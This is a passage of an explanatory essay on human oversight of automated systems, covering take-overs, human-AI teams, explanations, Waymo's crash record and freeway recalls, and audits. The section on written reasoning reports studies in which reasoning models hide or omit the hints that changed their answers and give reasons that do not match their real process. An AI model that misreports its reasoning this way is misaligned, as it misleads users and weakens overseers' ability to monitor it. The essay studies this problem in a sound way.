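The danger often grew briefly after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind a truck and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 of the take-overs, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the lowest point came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

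The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes have slowed the car enough, whoever is driving. But the finding does support leaving automatic emergency braking on during those seconds, which Uber failed to do. The recordings can't show how often people miss mistakes, because Wang and Zhou collected only cases in which somebody took over, which excludes drivers who never noticed a problem.

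### When a person improves on the machine

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect removes the time pressure, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

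Adding a human reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer corrects four of its ten errors but also overrules six of its right answers. That leaves 88 cases right, two fewer than without her, even though she caught 40% of the errors. To improve the result, she has to correct more errors than she introduces. That gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

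Results varied widely around the average. The combination tended to beat both people and AI when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was better. This fits the example, since people who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the machine. Combinations also did better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, than when they were choosing between options. Post-editing a translation involves both, because the translator must first decide whether a sentence is wrong and then write a better one.

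These results don't apply directly to a safety driver or to today's AI. In most of the experiments, people were asked to consider every case, so the results don't show whether anyone can stay alert for hours. The AI systems were also older and generally weaker than current ones. If AI has since overtaken people at more of these tasks, reviewers will now improve the outcome less often.

### Who gets the blame?

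Some critics also object that oversight can shift blame onto the person overseeing the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having little control over how the system behaved.

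The Tempe crash partly fits this description. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing to the crash. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She bore some responsibility, since she had a clear view, a brake pedal and a duty to watch, but she had no say in the decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic braking or remove the second operator.

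Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People often can't do what such rules expect of them, and the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system too flawed to use without one. He would require agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before they rely on that oversight.

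Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes a similar case about content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts that software has marked as suspicious. They work under pressure, follow strict instructions and see only what the software sends them, so they have responsibility but little power. Clyde also points out that a company with enough people to review every decision properly wouldn't need the automation. A company could still review a well-chosen part of the decisions, as the travel site did with its lowest-scoring translations.

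In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) accept that much oversight fails and set out what a person needs to oversee a system effectively. She must have enough power to change what the system does, enough access to information to know when she should, enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

These conditions help distinguish the failures. The operator in Tempe had a clear view of the road and could have braked, but she wasn't watching. Clyde's moderators may be attentive and well-meaning but lack the power to change the system that selects their cases. The agent who answered "no" about the school bus could influence the car, but it is still unknown whether she had a good enough view. Better cameras might help her but wouldn't help the moderators.

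A company can test whether the people watching its system meet the conditions. The travel site could plant 100 known errors among the translations its reviewers read and count how many they flag. Uber could have watched a random hour of its recordings each week to see how often its operators were looking at the road.

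## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

People need enough information to recognise a system's mistakes before they can correct them. Explanations are meant to provide it, but in experiments they have rarely helped people make better decisions, and some have made people more likely to accept wrong advice. The explanations that have helped are mainly those that make an answer quick to check.

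### How programs produce explanations

Many explanations score each input by how much it influenced the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) discusses two popular programs that do this, LIME and SHAP, which in principle work with any model. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the result changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for similar inputs. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result.

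Suppose a video app predicts a 60% chance that the woman in Phoenix will watch a clip about knife sharpening. The model uses two facts, that she recently watched cooking videos and that it is Sunday evening. With neither fact, it would predict 10%. With only the cooking videos, it would predict 30%, and with only the day and time, it would still predict 10%.

| How the program measures influence | Cooking videos | Sunday evening |
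|---|---|---|
| Add one fact to the 10% prediction | 20 points | 0 points |
| Remove one fact from the 60% prediction | 50 points | 30 points |
| Average over both orders, as SHAP does | 35 points | 15 points |

All three rows are correct, but they give different impressions of what the app did. SHAP's scores have the advantage of adding up to 50 points, the full difference between 10% and 60%.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan because she earns £30,000, and tells her it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. A program finds a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the inputs that reverses the decision. The applicant learns what would have helped without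 having to understand a model that may contain millions of variables. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. The bank might also have lent to her on her current salary if she had owed less on her credit card, and she may find that debt easier to change than her salary.

Translation tools can highlight words that are probably wrong. For example, a second model might compare the Lisbon hotel review with its translation and highlight "exquisite" in "The breakfast was exquisite". The highlight shows the reader where to look, but it is a guess that the word is wrong and doesn't explain why the first model chose it.

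A language model can also write reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "You might like this clip because you enjoy cooking." It writes the sentence one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reason matches the calculation that ranked the clip first.

### Why explanations can be unfaithful

LIME's formula only approximates the model, so its scores can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. A counterfactual is easier to test because anyone with access to the system can change the input and run it again. But a true counterfactual can still leave out other facts that mattered just as much.

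Companies can also mislead people through their choice of method. Bordt and colleagues argue that the provider of an explanation can usually pick from many plausible ones, and that the recipient can't detect this. An app company that wanted to hide its use of the time of day could publish the first row of the table, in which Sunday evening scores zero.

Researchers test a model's written reasons by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, including some that invited the model to agree with someone. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. When a hint changed its answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint only 39.7% of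 the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate, did so 89.9% of the time.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the intermediate steps but only 28.6% of the final replies, which are the part most users read. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that a short reply leaves out most of the working, whatever it contains.

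These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Young reports that three automatic methods for judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an answer and find a good argument for it, and that argument could then be part of the real reason the model chose the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns against assuming that one measure of faithfulness works for other models and tasks.

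But other methods have found similar problems. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two pieces of written reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as when the model gave the same answer both times. GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer. Some of the other models changed their answers too rarely to judge individually.

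Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing real users' prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For the small Qwen3-8B model, tools that inspect the model's internals were no better at identifying correct explanations than reading the transcript.

Faithful reasons can also lead to a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. The reverse problem matters in medicine, where *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give complete and correct reasons that did not produce its answer. A doctor who checks those reasons against a textbook will not detect the mismatch.

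### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Many early studies found that people made better decisions with an AI system's advice and explanations than they did alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often, including blind trust, would have improved their results.

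To avoid this, the team used AI systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, though not all passed the screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

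On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The book reviews and logic questions gave the same result, and having a person choose the highlighted phrases in the reviews didn't help either.

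The averages combine two opposite effects. With the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel out. For example, an AI might get 42 of 50 reviews right. If explanations make people 2 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on those 42, they gain 0.84 correct answers on average. If explanations also make them 10 points less likely to answer correctly on the other 8, they lose 0.8.

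A highlight can mislead by directing attention to the evidence for one answer. A reader who sees a cheerful first sentence highlighted may stop there and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting the evidence for both answers seemed to reduce this problem but gave no significant overall improvement. Explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong about book reviews, an exception to the general pattern. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily see these mistakes and so learned to trust the AI less.

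People might catch more mistakes if something made them think before accepting the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. One group saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

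| How people got the suggestion | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Immediately, with an explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| After being made to think, with an explanation | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But people without AI did far better on the questions the AI got wrong, and the two groups with AI did about equally well across all questions. The improvement also applied only to finding the ingredient. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could have been chance.

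Since everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also got an explanation, the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance the explanations caused. It does show that people don't always use an explanation when they have one. People who trusted the AI and liked using it more also did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses the design users say they prefer may get one that leads them to catch fewer mistakes.

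### The cost of checking

People are more likely to check an answer if the explanation saves them work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the exit it chose, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path passed through a wall.

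Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Solving a large maze by hand takes a lot of effort, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly easy. When the researchers described the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people had to trace each step themselves, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation.

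In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people. The researchers had also programmed the explanation to expose every mistake, whereas a real system that could detect the crossing could correct its answer. The result shows that people will reject advice they can see is wrong, but not that real explanations will make mistakes so visible.

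Money mattered too. Over-reliance was lower when participants earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. A simple rule captures both effects. If p is the chance that a suggestion is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one and c is the cost of a check that always finds the right answer, then checking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

If one suggestion in five is wrong, checking a suggestion gains a person an average of 10 cents with the higher bonus and 0.2 cents with the lower one. This calculation is simpler than the researchers' account, which includes mental effort and differences between people, but it helps explain why people have less reason to check a better system. If one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong, a check gains an average of 0.05 cents even with the higher bonus, so checking would be worthwhile only if an explanation made it nearly effortless.

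Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that most of the conflicting results about explanations can be accounted for by whether the explanation lets people verify the AI's answer. They compared 29 earlier results on this point. In the five where people could verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed an improvement from explanations. In three of those, people and AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

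The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the studies' results were known. The successful cases are also unusual. In trivia, for example, a quotation from a trusted source can prove an answer in seconds, but a judge who learns that a defendant's age influenced a risk score still can't tell whether the defendant will commit another crime.

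If this view is right, an explanation can help a user even if it isn't faithful. The maze path helped people even though no real AI had produced it, because they could check it against the walls. But perfectly faithful influence scores can be useless to someone who can't tell whether the answer is right.

### Recommendations

The woman in Phoenix is the best judge of whether she likes a clip, and she can find out by watching a few seconds of it. An explanation might take as long to read, so it does little to make checking easier, but it could help her change what she sees. If she learns that the knife-sharpening clip appeared because she had watched two cooking videos, she might remove them from her history.

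A complete explanation would be hard to follow. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* describes a music recommender built for KKBOX, an Asian streaming service, using about seven million pairs of users and songs. The system used 185 features, many of which the designers calculated from the original data, such as how many songs a user played per session. It averaged the predictions of five models, and one part of the system contained over 1,000 decision trees, each at least 16 levels deep. To explain why a user got one song and not another, someone would have to compare the routes to both songs through all of these trees. The article concludes that an ordinary user couldn't understand the result.

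A shorter explanation has to leave most of this out, and whoever writes it decides what to keep. This is a particular problem in advertising because a company may not want to admit everything it knows about the viewer. Suppose the woman asks why she saw a shoe ad and reads, "This advertiser wants to reach people in Phoenix." That could be true of every ad she sees from local shops. It omits the prediction that she was likely to buy shoes, which raised the shop's bid enough to win the auction. She can confirm that she lives in Phoenix, but that doesn't help her find out what was omitted.

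### Translation

How much a translation tool's explanation helps depends on which languages the reader knows. If the tool highlights "exquisite" in the hotel review, a professional who reads Portuguese can check it against "esquisito" in seconds. For the woman in Phoenix, who doesn't read Portuguese, the highlight is only a reason to be suspicious. A link from "esquisito" to a dictionary entry that reads "strange, odd" would help her more, because she could check the translation without learning the language.

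Highlights also have to be accurate, and even the best program in the 2025 WMT contest missed most of the faulty text. If a document has 100 faulty words, a program with the same accuracy would highlight about 39 words, 11 of them faulty and 28 fine. A post-editor who relied on the highlights would miss the other 89 faulty words. To catch those, she has to read everything, so the highlights save her little time and might draw her attention away from the errors that aren't highlighted.

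Someone who knows only the original language can instead ask for the translation to be translated back. If the hotel guest who wrote the review did this and the Portuguese described the breakfast as "requintado", meaning refined, he would see at once that something had gone wrong. The software would have turned a text he can't read into one he can, much as the coloured line did with the maze. But a model that confuses "esquisito" with "exquisite" might make the same mistake in reverse and return his original sentence, giving him good reason to trust a bad translation. Using a different model for the return trip should reduce this risk, unless both models learned the same confusion.

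Written explanations of translation errors vary in how easily readers can check them. A reader who doesn't know Portuguese can look up "'Esquisito' means 'strange' in Portuguese, but this translation uses the Spanish meaning", but can only decide whether to believe "The tone is slightly too positive". Quality scores are also hard for that reader to check, although they can help a company decide which translations need human review.

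### Driving

A passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't read an explanation in time to prevent a mistake. At 240 words a minute, a 12-word sentence takes three seconds to read, and in that time a car that updates its plan ten times a second has updated it 30 times. The passenger also isn't driving, so she couldn't correct a bad decision even if she understood it.

An explanation might still make the ride less confusing. If the taxi stops at a green light and a screen shows "Waiting for a cyclist", the passenger can look out of the window and see whether there is one. "Slowing down because of possible danger ahead" is much harder to check, and it could reassure her whether or not the car is driving well. Explanations were risky in the experiments because they had this effect.

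The driver of a Level 2 car has to act, but a short warning is more useful to her than a reason. She needs to hear "brake" and the direction of the danger, and she can learn why the software missed a pedestrian after the car has stopped.

Remote agents may benefit more from explanations than passengers do, because they have a few seconds and can influence the car. If the Waymo car in Austin had sent its agent an enlarged image of the school bus's stop arms with its question, she could have checked the most important fact at a glance. This would have worked only if the car had detected the stop arms, and it wouldn't help with hazards the car missed.

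Some driving models now write out their reasons as they drive. If a model writes "Slowing for the cyclist on the right" before it brakes, an investigator can test that explanation by removing the cyclist from the recording and running the model again. If the car still slows down at the same place, the cyclist probably wasn't the cause. Young's results are a good reason to run such tests, but they come from multiple-choice questions and don't show how often a driving model's stated reasons are wrong.

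### What developers and investigators gain

Developers can use explanations that wouldn't help a passenger or a reader, because they can look at many decisions together and then change the system. An engineer at a video app might examine 500 clips that users rejected and find that Sunday evening had the highest influence score in 300 of them. The model may be relying too much on the time, and she can test this by removing that input, retraining the model and comparing the results. If the explanations were misleading, she would lose some time but find out from the test.

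Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, because the people who produce the explanation and those who use it both want to improve the system. They contrast it with adversarial settings, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant it has rejected. The bank knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that makes the decision look sound.

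An outside investigator could check whether the bank's explanation is consistent with its decision, but a consistent explanation can still be misleading. Bordt and colleagues argue that an investigator with enough access to test the explanation properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly. For example, she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the result changes. If society isn't willing to leave the bank any discretion over how it explains its decisions, the only solution they see is to ban black-box models for those decisions and require simpler ones whose workings people can follow.

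Crash investigators also rely on records more than on explanations written afterwards. In Tempe, the NTSB used the car's data to find out why the software failed to predict the woman's path, and Uber's engineers could then fix the fault. An explanation of the fault would not have helped the operator in the seconds before the crash.

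## Can people supervise the whole system instead of each decision?

An engineer who looks for a pattern among 500 rejected clips is practising aggregate oversight, which means judging the recommender by many results at once. A few people can oversee an enormous number of decisions this way, but they can miss a serious fault that hardly affects the totals. For example, in 2026 Waymo published excellent crash figures, but California banned its cars from freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

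### Before and after release

Engineers usually test a new version of a system on recorded or simulated cases before they release it. Waymo assesses each new version of its driving software against set criteria and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to drive without a human driver. Tests on recorded or simulated cases cover only situations that have already happened or that somebody thought to include.

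In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and rolls it back if errors increase. If a service makes a billion decisions a day, a release to 1% of users produces ten million decisions on the first day, and a one-in-a-million fault would appear about ten times. Engineers will roll back only if they learn about those ten cases, which depends on the product. A car's sensors detect a crash, but a travel site gets no alert when its software mistranslates "strange" as "exquisite" in a review of a breakfast.

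After release, a company can check random samples and set an alarm on the error rate. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 translations a day and normally find about 100 errors. That number typically varies by about ten by chance, so an alarm set at 130 will rarely go off when nothing has changed. If the error rate doubles, the alarm will almost certainly go off on the first day. If it rises by only a tenth, the alarm has about a 3% chance of going off each day, and the average wait is about a month. The alarm also detects only changes, so it will never catch a fault that has been there since launch.

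Outsiders have three more tools: audits of a company's evidence, recalls that correct a defect in every affected product, and permits that let a regulator limit where a system may operate. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the car may stay in service throughout.

### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen translations and find no serious errors. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

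(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check 300 translations and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the translations contain one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to check three million translations and find no serious errors.

The research institute RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016, using the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. That would take 69 weeks at the four million miles a week that Waymo has reported.

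Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car struck them. A comparison of death rates that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet has to drive about 435 million miles for the comparison. Waymo agrees that it has driven too little to compare death rates and doesn't publish such a comparison.

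Waymo also changes its software as the miles add up. It combines the crashes from all versions because analyzing each version separately would leave too few miles for a reliable comparison. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of robotaxis so far, and researchers have studied automatic emergency braking in the same way. But it cannot establish that the newest version is safe, because a version released last week contributes very little of the data.

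### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance and how many Waymo's cars had. Most of the numbers are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
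| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the highest plausible rate is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, and Waymo adjusts them to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison can't adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is generally more dangerous.

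The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

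The IIHS study is a useful check because its researchers classified the crashes themselves, but it still relies on Waymo's reports and mileage. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers that information, so outsiders can't work out the other companies' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) similarly argues that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

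Other critics question the choice of human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low, since the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing modern robotaxis with a human fleet that includes old cars mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests that newer cars explain only a small part of the difference.

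Total crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though its crash rate per mile was falling.

According to Infobae, Koopman, the safety expert who criticised Waymo's response to the San Francisco blackout, has also argued that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles on freeways to include them in its own comparison, but its most persistent fault of 2026 appeared there.

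### The same fault in 3,871 cars

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It describes what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Later dates in the table come from news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
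| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | All the cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| Late July | The cars prepare to return to Bay Area freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
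| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise roadworks and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update was meant to correct both faults and to slow cars down when they might be in a work zone. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the cars' return to freeways in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A day later, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected them back on Bay Area freeways within days.

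The update didn't solve the problem. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October, three of them on 9 November. Waymo had tightened its cars' operating limits three days before that to keep them away from closures. The new recall covers about 4,500 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that on 20 November Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane fault. Waymo's freeway rides were still suspended on 25 November.

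### Why the average missed it

None of the reported entries into freeway roadworks caused a collision, so a count of crashes would miss them. According to the tucson.com article, the federal crash data for Phoenix included no incidents involving freeway construction, even though Waymo's filing describes six entries into roadworks there in April. Finding this kind of fault requires looking for dangerous behaviour as well as harm.

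Even if the entries had caused crashes, the average might barely have changed. Suppose a robotaxi drives 100 of every million miles near closed lanes, where it is 50 times as likely as a human driver to injure someone. If human drivers crash there at their usual rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69. Waymo could still truthfully claim 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though each passing robotaxi would expose road workers to 50 times the usual risk.

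Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). They were isolated in the sense that the cars drove millions of miles between them. But in the June filing Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, including those that had never entered a work zone. If one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, the car behind will probably do the same, as when seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day. There is little reason to worry about this with human drivers, because they make different mistakes from one another.

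This also weakens the rule of three, which assumes independent checks. If 900 of a fleet's 1,000 encounters with closures happen at the same ramp with the same signs, the 1,000 encounters provide much less evidence than 1,000 different closures would. Miles driven on open roads provide no evidence about how the fleet handles cones, however many there are.

However, a shared fault is easier to correct. Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks, which no government could do with human drivers. But if the correction is incomplete, every car has the incomplete version. Waymo's recall filing gives the number of times cars entered work zones but not the number of closures they handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. To show that its cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 varied closures in a row without a failure.

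Beyond construction zones, Waymo's cars also shared the school-bus fault behind the December 2025 recall, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations it was examining took place after Waymo said it had installed the update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case, in which cars on faster roads could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop.

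### What California's order adds

California acted on the pattern of incidents without waiting for an injury. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered areas with workers and equipment. The department noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrections that Waymo had made after May.

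The police encounter was a different kind of failure. On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving depends on social signals as well as written rules, and that most drivers would stay behind the police even if they had never seen the manoeuvre before. He doubts that this car would have hit anyone, but a traffic break protects people who may be clearing debris from a road they believe is empty.

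Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone entries, and Waymo's record on city streets is very good. The ban could make some journeys more dangerous if passengers travel by freeway with human drivers instead. Nobody can settle that yet, because there is no published safety comparison for freeways.

The order is still reasonable, because it leaves the cars on the streets where the evidence is strong and removes them from the roads where Waymo's corrections had failed. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problems. Meanwhile, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. If the state could only have allowed or banned the whole service, it would have had to either tolerate the fault or stop all of Waymo's driverless rides in California.

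### Auditing a feed

A social network's mistakes are harder to count than a robotaxi's, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, or measure what its system showed people. A company could pass a check of its procedures while its feed kept promoting posts that users would rather not see.

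Milli and colleagues carried out the second kind from outside the company, with 806 Twitter users. Those users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they felt the opposite about political ones. An auditor who reported only the overall preference would have missed this.

A sample of that size could also miss small groups. If a feed seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a random sample of 806 users would have a 45% chance of including none of them. An auditor would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of including even one, and many more to show that the feed caused the harm. She would do better to recruit extra people from groups she has reason to worry about, such as teenagers, much as a safety tester would seek out freeway closures.

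Audits of a feed also go out of date quickly. X has changed the weights in its formula and replaced the whole ranking system since Milli's team collected its tweets. A yearly audit could be accurate when published but out of date before the next one. Repeating a small set of measurements after every major change would help more, as long as the company didn't know which accounts the auditor was using.

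A company's staff can review a change to its software before it reaches users. In May 2025 the American public radio network NPR reported that Meta planned to automate its internal reviews of the risks of new features. It is odd to save human effort on these reviews, because a single decision by a reviewer can affect billions of later decisions by the software. A company that makes 1,000 significant changes a year and spends 20 hours reviewing each needs only about ten full-time reviewers.

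Companies have good reason to automate some reviews, since a new button colour doesn't need the same scrutiny as a change to what children see. The danger is that if software wrongly classifies a change as low risk, no person will look at it, and the company's records will show that it passed. People could check for such errors by reviewing a random sample of the changes that the software approved. If they found no serious mistakes in 300, they could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate of serious mistakes was below 1%.

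### Sampling translations

A sample of human ratings can reveal faults in a translation system and in the software that grades it. The organisers of the 2025 translation contest could expose the weakness of CometKiwi, a grading program, only because people had rated the same translations.

A company can run the same kind of test on its own texts, but it should sample each language separately. Suppose 1% of the travel site's published reviews are in Bhojpuri, and 10% of those contain a serious error. Those reviews add only 0.1 percentage points to the site's overall error rate, so a manager who looks at the total is unlikely to notice. A random sample of 10,000 reviews would include only about 100 in Bhojpuri. If the site instead sampled 300 Bhojpuri reviews, raters would find about 30 serious errors and could estimate the error rate at 10%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. Rating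 all 300 would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

The raters need to work without seeing the automatic scores. Otherwise some will follow the scores, as people followed wrong advice in the experiments on explanations, and the sample will overstate the grader's accuracy.

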